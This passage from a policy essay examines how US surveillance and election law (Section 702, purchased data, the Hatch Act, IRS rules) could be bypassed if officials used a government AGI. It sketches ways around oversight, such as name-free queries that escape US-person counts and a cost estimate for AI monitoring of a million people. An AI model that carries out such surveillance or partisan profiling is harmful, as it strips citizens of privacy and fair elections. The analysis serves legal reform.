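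The act cannot have caused the whole fall in queries, because the number had already halved before it passed. The FBI had introduced several of the same controls from 2021, and ODNI acknowledges that Congress "codified" some of them. The further drop to 5,518 came in the year the act took effect. ODNI attributes the low level since then largely to technical and policy controls and to individual caution about applying the new rules, though such caution can fade as people get used to them. According to The Record, the FBI did not explain the rise to 7,413 in the letter that reported it to Congress.

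The totals are also hard to interpret. They count each search term once, however often it is used, so a hundred searches for the same email address count as one, while a person with a phone number and three email addresses could account for four. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. In 2025 it recorded 3,934 terms for targets or subjects of its investigations, and 786 that it used mainly to protect the person, for example from a foreign cyberattack. The report doesn't give the purpose of most of the others, partly because the FBI began recording these purposes only in January 2025. A lower total doesn't show that the remaining searches were proper, since twenty searches for a president's opponents would barely change it.

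### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, under the transition rules, existing orders and directives last until their own expiry dates. Companies must still comply with them and are still protected from lawsuits. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA Court approved a one-year certification in March, though the order was still secret when the report was published. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the certification's expiry date as 17 March 2027.

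After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target whose messages it wanted to collect inside the United States. The court handled 278 individual orders in 2025, so it could not process 350,000 targets, and many of them would not qualify as agents of a foreign power. In June, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Such an order could cover collection abroad. If it also covered collection from cables inside the country without court approval, the president would need something like Yoo's argument to defend it.

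The government has a strong foreign intelligence case for renewing Section 702. It says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on the program (Michigan Public, 2026), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of increased risk to American forces in a statement quoted in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026). But the main dispute is about searches for Americans' communications. One bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged, while another, S. 3893, would require a warrant for those searches. A House amendment to add a warrant requirement failed in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

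ODNI argues that queries can protect Americans, because a search may identify the victim of a foreign hacker or show that a traveller only shares a terrorist's name. A strict warrant rule would obstruct such searches, since there is no probable cause to suspect a victim. Congress could address this objection with exceptions for consent and emergencies. Searching for 19,000 donors based only on an analyst's judgment is harder to defend. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, though she did not exclude the evidence.

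The debate over renewal is now also about who would use the power. Sledge reports that Democratic support collapsed in the spring after Trump chose a loyalist housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead ODNI temporarily. Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill as a way to renew Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as wanting to finish before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" after that. His party will then control Congress and will probably demand more limits. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) reports that 27 groups asked congressional leaders in November to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. The deadline helps opponents of the current rules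 because they can demand a warrant requirement in return for their votes.

### An AI that has already read the messages

FISA's rules on queries are designed for searches by term. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications, and the special protections apply when a term identifies a US person. But an analyst could ask an AGI which people in Ohio had discussed protests with foreigners that month. Because the request contains nobody's name or phone number, the FBI could argue that it needs no special approval, even if the answer lists 500 Americans. The request might also be left out of the yearly count of US-person queries. It would still have to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, as all queries must, but an official could say that it was about foreign influence.

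The system could also read every message on arrival and write a daily summary, without anyone running a query. The FBI has already had trouble deciding what counts as a query. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI tool had let staff filter stored messages by participant. The department had concluded that this was a query, but the FBI had not been recording it as one.

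An AGI would also make the 2024 reforms harder to enforce. Lawyers can audit 7,413 search terms in 180 days, but probably not seven million, each with a fluent reason written by the system. Another AI system could help with the audit and would be good at finding searches whose stated reason didn't match the file, but it would be less able to detect when an official had given a plausible but false reason.

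A warrant requirement would be easy to avoid if it used the present definition of a query. Congress could instead require a court order before an official receives information about an identifiable American, however the system found it. Intelligence agencies already limit access to such information without a court when they replace an American's name in a report with "a U.S. person". Readers who want the name must ask for it and show why they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025. The number nearly doubled from the year before, mainly because of one report on foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

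An AGI could hide names in the same way and keep them hidden until a judge approved the request. The protection would be weaker if the official reading the report could also use an AGI, because that AGI could often identify the unnamed person from the other details.

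## Buying and combining data without a warrant

An official who wants to identify someone whom an intelligence report calls only "a U.S. person" can often buy the missing details. Companies record where phones go, what their owners buy and which websites they visit, and federal agencies can buy much of this data without a judge's approval. The government also holds tax, benefit and immigration records, which it used to keep largely separate. By combining these two sources, an agency could use an AI system to profile most of the population without intercepting any messages.

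### Records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but not every way the government obtains information counts as a search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", the government does not conduct a search when it gets such records from a company, so the Constitution requires no warrant. Congress has since passed laws that give bank and phone records some protection.

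*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which showed his location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search and generally needed a warrant. It reasoned partly that, before digital records, following a suspect for long was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody had done it to them.

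The Supreme Court extended this protection to data from phone apps in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police in Virginia had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Justice Elena Kagan answered that two hours is enough to see who attended a political rally, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wondered whether the Court was giving the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

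Both decisions concern records that police demanded from a company. Google has since moved its location histories onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but data brokers still sell similar records.

### Buying instead of demanding

Agencies argue that buying data is not a search because it compels nobody to hand anything over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. The agency was buying phone location data in bulk, including data from phones in the United States. It stored the U.S. data separately and had let staff search it five times in two and a half years.

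According to Resch in *Surveillance for Sale*, no court has squarely decided whether agencies may buy such data without a warrant, but Resch thinks *Chatrie* makes the agencies' position harder to defend. If the government needs a warrant to demand two hours of someone's movements, it is hard to see why it should be able to buy two years of them without one. But the Court did not say when people have "truly shared" their data, and a broker can argue that users did so when they gave an app permission.

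Resch describes two main ways that data gets from a phone to an agency. Brokers pay some app developers to include their code, which reports the phone's location. The other route is the automated auction for an advertising space, which sends the phone's advertising number, and often its coordinates, to many possible bidders. Even the losing bidders can keep this data. *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) describes how Customs and Border Protection has used such data. The records usually carry a device number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at the same address is easy to connect to its owner.

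Advisers appointed by the Director of National Intelligence raised concerns about these purchases in a report finished in January 2022 and released in June 2023. The Washington Times (2023) quotes their finding that purchased data covers "nearly everyone", at a level of sensitivity that once required targeted collection. They warned that phone records could identify every person who attended a protest. They also found that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). Without that knowledge, the agencies can't tell whether anyone is misusing the data.

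In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter from the NSA's director, who acknowledged buying records of internet connections, including connections that began and ended inside the United States. Such records show which computers communicated and when, but not what anyone wrote. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

Police agencies have disclosed less. Resch lists Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service among the customers of location brokers or related firms. The FBI's director told the Senate in March 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI told the Senate three years later that it does buy location data. In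 September 2026, ODNI published its first report with statistics on the intelligence agencies' purchases. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to require the same of federal police agencies, which can use the data to arrest someone more easily than intelligence agencies can.

### Bills to stop the purchases

Wyden and Senator Rand Paul introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House added a similar ban to the yearly defense bill in 2023 without opposition, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, but congressional leaders removed it from the final text. The House passed the act itself in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199 according to Bastion Daily (2026), but the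 Senate never voted on it.

The bill's successor is part of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which keeps the old name for its section on data brokers and would also renew Section 702 for four years. The Office of Rep. Lofgren cites advances in AI as one reason for the new bill and says it would ban purchases by "the federal government", but the data-broker section's title mentions only federal law enforcement. If the ban covered only law enforcement, the Defense Intelligence Agency could keep buying data. POGO, a watchdog group, lists a second bill on the subject, the SAFE Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee.

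Congress had enacted neither when Section 702 lapsed in June. According to Baratta, Senator Mike Rounds plans to renew the program through the defense bill. If that succeeded, supporters of a ban would lose their leverage. A section of another bill, H.R. 5167, listed by Bill Sponsor, would require defense intelligence units to avoid buying the same data twice, which presupposes that the purchases will continue.

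In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed an order barring the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold to federal agencies, from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. The proposed order included an exception for national security and law enforcement.

### Joining the government's own databases

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "information silos". It requires agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate them. It also directs agencies to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated purpose is to find waste and fraud, which is a reasonable use of joined records, since a benefits office without access to death records may keep paying people who have died.

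The Privacy Act also generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record to another agency without the person's written consent. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which an agency can create by publishing a notice, as long as the use is compatible with the reason it collected the record. In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, which require agencies to sign a written agreement, get approval from internal review boards and notify the public before they compare databases. Agencies must also verify a match and let the person contest it before they cut off that person's benefits.

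These matching rules mainly cover checks on federal benefits, debts under benefit programmes, and federal staff and payroll records. If an agency joined tax and immigration files to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to organise protests, that would probably not count as a "matching program" under the act. The act's general limits on disclosure and its ban on keeping records of First Amendment activity would still apply, but only to records about citizens and permanent residents.

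Tax records have stronger protection. The tax code makes them confidential but lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to officers who are "personally and directly engaged" in investigating particular crimes. In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed that ICE could use this exception to find people who had been ordered to leave the country. ICE then requested information on about 1.28 million people, though officers are very unlikely to have been personally investigating that many. In August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them. In November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington blocked the sharing as probably unlawful. But in February 2026 the federal appeals court there declined to block the agreement in a separate case brought by immigrant groups.

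Courts have protected other records less. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit against their access continued. In December a San Francisco judge who had earlier stopped the Medicaid health programme from sharing data with ICE allowed it to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

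The Social Security case also showed a risk to elections. The DOGE team had obtained access to find fraud, but in January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that a team member had privately signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to analyse voter rolls and overturn election results in some states. The government said it had no evidence that Social Security data had reached the group.

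### The cost of watching a million people

Until recently, an agency that held all this data could not have examined most of it. A rough calculation shows how much AI changes that. Suppose an agency wants to review one day in the lives of a million people, first from what they wrote and then from where they went. The assumptions are:

- Each person writes 750 words a day. This comes to about 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge.
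- An analyst reads 250 words a minute, needs two minutes to examine a map of one person's day, and costs $50 an hour.
- Each phone records 720 locations a day, the figure for Google's service in *Chatrie*. Ordinary software reduces these to a list of stops that takes 300 tokens.
- For each person, the AI system reads the data plus 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a note of 100 tokens.
- The system costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These were Anthropic's prices for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025.

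| One day, one million people | Analyst hours | Cost of analysts | Cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50,000 | $2.5 million | $2,000 |
| Movements | 33,000 | $1.7 million | $1,300 |

Reading the messages would take 6,250 analysts working eight hours each, or one for every 160 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people in 1989. With AI, the same reading would cost about $730,000 a year. Even a model that cost ten times as much would cost less than 1 percent of the analysts' pay.

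The estimate leaves out the price of the data, storage and engineers. The half about messages is also less realistic, because agencies can't simply buy private messages and would have to use public posts or messages they already held. The AI system would also make mistakes. If it flagged 1 percent of people each day, or 10,000 cases, the agency would need about 200 analysts to spend ten minutes checking each one, and it could avoid paying them by acting on the flags without checking.

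Most surveillance law applies when the government acquires information. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are about obtaining records, and FISA's definition of electronic surveillance covers only acquisition. In *Chatrie* the Court repeated an old principle that a search is "good or bad when it starts", which makes it hard to argue that analysing lawfully obtained data years later is a new search. An agency that bought a city's phone locations in 2022, when nobody had time to look at most of them, could have an AI system examine them all in 2026 without new legal authority.

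ODNI (2024) has accepted that data considered "not especially sensitive on its own" can threaten privacy when agencies combine it using sophisticated tools. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said that buying huge amounts of data and having AI analyse it could amount to mass surveillance, and is "not currently restricted by law" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). He slightly overstates this, since the Privacy Act restricts some files on political activity. But a domestic-use ban that regulated only collection would miss most of the harm. Slotkin's bill avoids this by covering AI monitoring whatever the data's source.

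### Whether purchased data is fair to use

The Biden administration opposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the data that American agencies could not. This objection has some force. If an advertiser can learn that a phone was outside a military base every night for a week, it seems odd to keep that from a counterintelligence officer. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch similarly asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade a man's privacy when an officer could follow him for just as long without a warrant.

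The best argument for requiring a warrant is that purchased data removes a practical limit on surveillance. An officer who follows one man for two hours can't follow anyone else, so he needs some reason to choose that man. An agency that buys data can track everyone in it at once, and can look back at people whom nobody had a reason to follow at the time. The buyer also matters, since an advertiser can't arrest or deport anyone. Congress recognized this in 2024, when it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

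Supporters of the purchases also say that people agreed to share the data. But someone who lets a weather app use their location has hardly agreed to let the police see where they sleep. Resch reports that Jake Laperruque, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares buying the data to paying a landlord for a spare key to a tenant's home. The comparison is imperfect, because a broker has its own copy of the data, while a landlord has no right to let the police in.

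The argument from consent is much stronger for public posts. People who publish their opinions under their own names can't reasonably object if a police officer reads them, but they have a better objection if an AI system reads ten years of their posts and combines them with everyone else's. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) reports that contractors already offer Homeland Security tools that scan millions of posts and summarise them with AI, and argues for barring agencies from using AI to monitor individuals' public statements. Such a ban would also stop police from using AI to find threats posted against a school.

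A narrower rule would let agencies analyse public or purchased data about a person once they had a specific reason to look at that person, and require a court order to profile anyone else. This would stop the protest ranking whether the data came from a broker, a tax return or a public post. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on purchases, which leave invoices, because the only record of an analysis may be the logs that the agency chooses to keep.

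## Rules against using government to win elections

An agency that can profile every resident could also work out what would persuade each one to vote. Separate American statutes are meant to keep that kind of advantage from the party in power. Congress wrote most of them after scandals, and assumed that officials would have to do the work themselves.

### The Hatch Act

In 1938, newspapers reported that officials of the Works Progress Administration, a federal jobs programme, were pressing workers to support favoured candidates. Congress passed the Hatch Act the next year. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Overview*, the act is meant to keep federal programmes nonpartisan, protect employees from political coercion, and base promotion on merit.

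The Hatch Act forbids executive-branch employees to use their "official authority or influence" to affect an election. They also may not do political work on duty, in a government building, in uniform or in a government car. Most staff of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies may not take an active part in a campaign even off duty. The penalties in the United States Code's *Political Activities* (2015) include a reprimand, dismissal, a ban of up to five years on federal employment, and a fine of up to $1,000.

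The act doesn't cover the president, the vice president or members of the armed forces, though the Defense Department has its own rules for service members. White House staff and senior Senate-confirmed appointees whose duties continue outside office hours may do political work at their desks, as long as the Treasury doesn't pay for it. The stricter rule for the security agencies exempts Senate-confirmed appointees, such as the FBI's director.

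There is a good reason to exempt a president, who leads a party and has to campaign. But it produces odd results. On 14 August 2026, at an official White House event on violent crime in Nassau County, New York, President Trump urged the audience to elect the Republican candidate for governor. The Hatch Act allowed him to. The Steady State (2026), in *The Steady State Files Hatch Act Complaint Against Attorney General Blanche*, could only ask for an investigation of the attorney general and the FBI's director, who had spoken before him under their official titles. (The Steady State is a group of former national security officials.)

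AGI would make the president's exemption from the Hatch Act matter much more. Until now, a president who wanted the government to help his campaign has needed employees to do the work, and the act binds them. If he types the request into a government AI himself, no employee has done anything political. The official who gave him access would have broken the law only if the purpose was to affect an election, and a president has many other uses for AI.

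### Who punishes senior officials

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency, investigates complaints. It can bring cases against most employees before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides on discipline. It reports violations by Senate-confirmed appointees to the president instead, and by custom it has done the same for senior White House staff, so the president decides whether to punish his own officials for helping him.

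Presidents rarely discipline senior appointees who break the Hatch Act. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) found that two of President Obama's cabinet secretaries had broken it, Kathleen Sebelius in 2012 and Julián Castro in 2016, and he disciplined neither. In 2019 OSC recommended that President Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused. CREW is a watchdog group that files many Hatch Act complaints. According to its *White House staff will now face real consequences*, more than 100 complaints were filed against senior officials in Trump's first term, and none led to discipline. OSC later found that at least 13 senior officials had broken the act before the 2020 election. Junior civil servants often faced discipline for lesser violations, according to CREW's *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act*.

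In May 2024 OSC announced that it would start bringing cases against White House officers before the board. In February 2025 Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but in March an appeals court let the firing take effect, and he dropped the case. In April the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025) ended the 2024 policy and returned White House cases to the president, on the grounds that the board might lack jurisdiction over such officers. It also paused new cases against people who had left the government. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Regarding Jurisdiction Over Former Employees* (2025) ended that pause in December.

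By August 2025 the acting head of OSC was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. CREW therefore had to send Greer its complaint about the commerce secretary, a fellow cabinet member, according to a letter cited in CREW's *Hatch Act Complaint Administration Officials re NYC Mayoral Race* (2025).

OSC still pursues Hatch Act cases. In May 2025 it reported that Martin O'Malley, who had run Social Security under President Biden, had spoken against a candidate in an official interview, according to Federal News Network's *What the Hatch Act’s return to the status quo means for feds* (2025). In August 2026 it filed disciplinary complaints against two federal employees, according to *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (Newhouse, 2026), which also reports a watchdog's charge that violations by senior officials had gone unpunished for months. By September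 some investigations had run for nearly a year, according to *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up* (Newhouse, 2026), so a complaint made early in a campaign may still be open after the election.

A week after the 2026 midterm elections, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) to recommend the dismissal of Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. CREW says Miller attacked one Democratic Senate candidate at least 25 times while acting in his official capacity. If Trump refuses to dismiss him, CREW wants OSC to take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but OSC stopped bringing cases against White House officers there in April 2025. If a ban on domestic use of state AGI had the same penalties as the Hatch Act, an official who used the AGI for the president's campaign would probably face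 little risk of punishment until the president left office.

### The tax service and the president's opponents

In 1969, under pressure from the White House and a Senate subcommittee, the IRS secretly set up a unit, later known as the Special Services Staff, to gather information on activist groups. The Church Committee found that the unit had opened files on about 8,600 people and 2,900 organisations. The Justice Department and the FBI, which was then also running COINTELPRO, supplied many of the names. The unit chose people largely for their politics, with little sign that they had evaded tax, and its files covered politicians and newspaper columnists as well as radicals. A new IRS commissioner abolished the unit in August 1973.

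The Nixon White House also kept its own lists of political opponents. In 1971 John Dean, the president's counsel, wrote a memo about how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies". In September 1972 he gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked for investigations of them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. The staff of Congress's joint tax committee later examined the tax records of people on the lists and found no evidence that the White House had caused any of them to be audited. But after pressure from Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman, the IRS interviewed Lawrence O'Brien, a leading figure in McGovern's campaign, before the election instead of waiting until it was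 over.

Congress then tightened the law twice. Presidents could open tax returns to other officials by executive order until 1976, when Congress required a president who wants someone's return to sign a written request naming that person and report it to the joint tax committee. A 1998 provision of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Making such a request, or failing to report one, can bring up to five years in prison.

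This is the best-designed of the election-related limits, because it binds the president by name and doesn't require proof of a political motive. An AGI would still expose gaps in it:

- The ban covers requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS. If the White House could query the IRS's own AI system, it could argue that it had asked neither, and the system would have no legal duty to report the request.
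- The ban protects a "particular taxpayer". An official could ask for audits of every nonprofit with certain kinds of donor and spending, after an AI system had chosen the criteria so that they fitted mostly the other party's allies.
- The attorney general is exempt.

The last gap, the exemption for attorneys general, mattered in 2026. Trump had sued the IRS for $10 billion over a contractor's leak of his tax returns, and on 19 May the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, signed an order that "forever barred" the IRS from pursuing claims against Trump (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s IRS Settlement Includes Dropping Tax Cases, Audits* (2026)). The Justice Department told ABC News (2026) that the bar applied only to existing audits. Public Citizen's *Letter re 26 U.S.C. § 7217* (2026) had warned beforehand that the exemption couldn't protect a request that really came from the president,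 since the law also covers indirect requests.

In July, Judge Kathleen Williams declared the settlement void (Office of Rep. Larson, *Judge nixes Trump’s IRS weaponization deal*, 2026). She reasoned that Trump controlled both sides and "there was never a question as to who would prevail" (Rainey, *Judge Blasts Trump’s ‘Improper’ $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS*, 2026). The public found out about the deal because it involved a lawsuit, whereas an instruction to an AI system that selects returns for audit would leave no court file.

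### Propaganda and covert action

Since the early 1950s, Congress's yearly spending laws have barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The ban doesn't define those words. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, interprets them to cover self-praise by agencies, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda (material that hides its government origin).

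GAO calls material purely partisan only if it has no real connection with the agency's official work, and almost everything has some connection. In 2004 it cleared advertisements for a new Medicare law despite finding notable omissions in them, but it objected to government videos that television stations had broadcast as news, because viewers couldn't tell who had made them. The Justice Department disagreed about the videos, and the Bush administration told agencies to follow the department's view. An agency that used an AGI to post comments under false names would probably break the rule. But it could use the AGI to send every voter a personal letter about the president's achievements, as long as the agency signed each one. Agencies couldn't do this before because writing millions of different letters cost too much.

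In 1991 Congress put Executive Order 12333's ban on covert action to influence American politics into a statute. The statute defines covert action as secret activity to influence conditions abroad. It stops the CIA from planting a story in a foreign newspaper so that Americans will read it, but it doesn't cover a secret campaign aimed only at voters in Ohio. Executive Order 12333 and the limits on what each agency may do would still restrict such a campaign. The statute sets no penalty for violations.

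A dispute during the government shutdown of October 2025 suggests how automation could weaken these rules. The Education Department rewrote furloughed employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators for the shutdown. A federal judge stopped the practice the next month, ruling that the department had violated the employees' First Amendment rights by attributing its message to them. If an AI system had answered the department's mail under the system's own name, no employee could have brought that claim.

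### Polling places and voter rolls

Under a criminal law from 1865, federal officials can be imprisoned for up to five years for sending "troops or armed men" to a polling place, unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. A court would probably treat an armed robot as a substitute for troops, but the law would not cover an unarmed drone that recognised the faces of people in the queue. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the drone intimidated voters, which is a separate crime. Another law, originally part of the Hatch Act, makes it a crime for federal administrators to use their authority to affect the election of a president or member of Congress. Only prosecutors who answer to the attorney general can bring these charges in federal court, and they almost never charge officials under either law.

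Current disputes are about voter rolls. States run American elections and keep these lists. In 2025 the Justice Department began demanding full copies, including details that states normally withhold, such as driver's licence and partial Social Security numbers. It said it was checking that states removed ineligible people, which federal law requires them to attempt. By June 2026 it had sought the data from 30 states and the District of Columbia. That month the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the demands, rejecting the one for Michigan's roll, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*. Harding (2026), in *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, thought the case could reach the Supreme Court.

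In the autumn another federal judge struck down the Justice Department's whole plan to check voter rolls against immigration databases and press states to remove people (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*). The ruling also stopped the department's programme from using rolls that states had handed over willingly (Rivas 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*). A court order that restricts how the government uses data it already holds is unusual and worth copying. The dispute is not settled, however, since CBS News also reported that the Supreme Court had allowed the use of a database to review voter rolls.

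Parties can already obtain most states' public voter lists, which usually show names, addresses and which elections people voted in. With the identifying numbers that states withhold from these lists, a computer can reliably match each voter to tax, benefit and immigration files. An AGI could then help officials find people who are wrongly registered, find eligible voters who oppose them and have an error in their paperwork, or write to each voter about the benefit they are most afraid of losing.

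### Three requests to a government AI

Incumbents may lawfully have civil servants analyse a popular policy and then announce it just before an election, even if they chose it mainly to win votes. Forethought's rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests has to distinguish this kind of governing from campaigning. Existing law does so mostly by looking at an activity's purpose and who pays for it. Suppose that, three weeks before an election, a White House aide makes three requests to a government-owned AI system.

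Suppose a White House aide asks a state-controlled AGI to draft a speech on drug prices for the president to give to a rally-sized crowd in Pennsylvania. If the speech explains a policy, drafting it is official work wherever the president speaks. If it ends by asking for votes, the Treasury may not pay for the aide's political work, so the campaign should cover the cost. That rule makes sense for aircraft and hotels, but a 4,000-token speech costs only two cents at $5 per million tokens, the price used above for a small model. The campaign could pay for thousands of speeches and still benefit from a system it could not have built.

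An aide might ask an AGI to test five versions of a message on different groups of voters. Agencies routinely test public messages, and a health department should know which wording persuades young men to get vaccinated. Testing on "undecided voters in the closest districts" has an obvious electoral purpose, and the Hatch Act forbids the aide to use official authority for it. Testing on "adults under 40 in Pennsylvania" could serve either purpose, and the law provides no test for telling which. National party committees have usually paid for presidents' political polling, which keeps some of this work outside government. An AGI that could accurately simulate voters' reactions would remove the need for these polls and for the party to pay for them.

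**Finding the weaknesses in the opposing party's coalition** is the closest to plain campaigning. In January 2007 a White House aide showed political appointees at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, slides listing Democratic seats the Republicans hoped to win. Witnesses said the agency's head, Lurita Doan, then asked how the agency could help "our candidates". The Office of Special Counsel found that Doan had broken the Hatch Act, and she resigned the following year. But an aide could instead ask which Democratic senators' supporters would gain most from a farm bill. Presidents need to know that to pass laws, and the answer would contain much of the same information.

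The Hatch Act would not apply if the president made any of these requests in person. The propaganda rule would not cover the last one, because analysis that stays inside the White House isn't publicity. A general rule lets agencies spend money only for purposes Congress approved, but a rival candidate would struggle to learn of the request, let alone get a court to hear a case about it. An official could also present the third request as security work, just as the FBI analyst who searched for a campaign's donors cited foreign influence.

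### Giving the opposition the same system

Another approach is to let the opposing party make the same requests. Forethought proposes giving legislators from more than one party the same access as the head of state, and building up the legislature's own technical expertise. If the president's staff could use a system to study voters, the opposing party's leaders in Congress could use it too. Forethought argues that even the strongest leaders have reason to want such protections, because they don't know who will hold power later.

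The main advantage is that nobody has to prove a motive. The Congressional Budget Office is a loose precedent. Congress created it in 1974, amid fights with Nixon over spending, to avoid depending on the White House's figures, and both parties use its work.

The market now provides much of this equality, because campaigns can buy most of the leading models. The 30 days of early government access envisaged in the June 2026 executive order could reduce it. If a developer gave the government a new model in early October of an election year, the president's side might be the only one with access to it for most of the last month of the campaign.

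Even if both parties have access to the same model, the White House could combine it with federal records that the opposition never sees. Giving those records to both parties would be worse for the people they describe. Limiting access to the two parties would also shut out independents and primary challengers. If the system is good at manipulating people, voters may be no better off when both sides use it, so banning anyone in government from using its most persuasive capabilities in campaigns seems safer.

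The opposition would also need a copy of the AGI that the executive doesn't run. Otherwise the president's staff might be able to read the opposition's requests and learn its strategy from them.

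## Limits written into AI contracts

A company that sells AI to the government can ban domestic uses through its contract, just as Congress can by law. The first real test of a domestic-use ban on a leading AI system came in early 2026, when Anthropic tried to keep such a term in its contract. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use clause instead, which would let it use the system for any purpose the law does not forbid.

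### Anthropic's two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department didn't treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

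That autumn the department began planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services.

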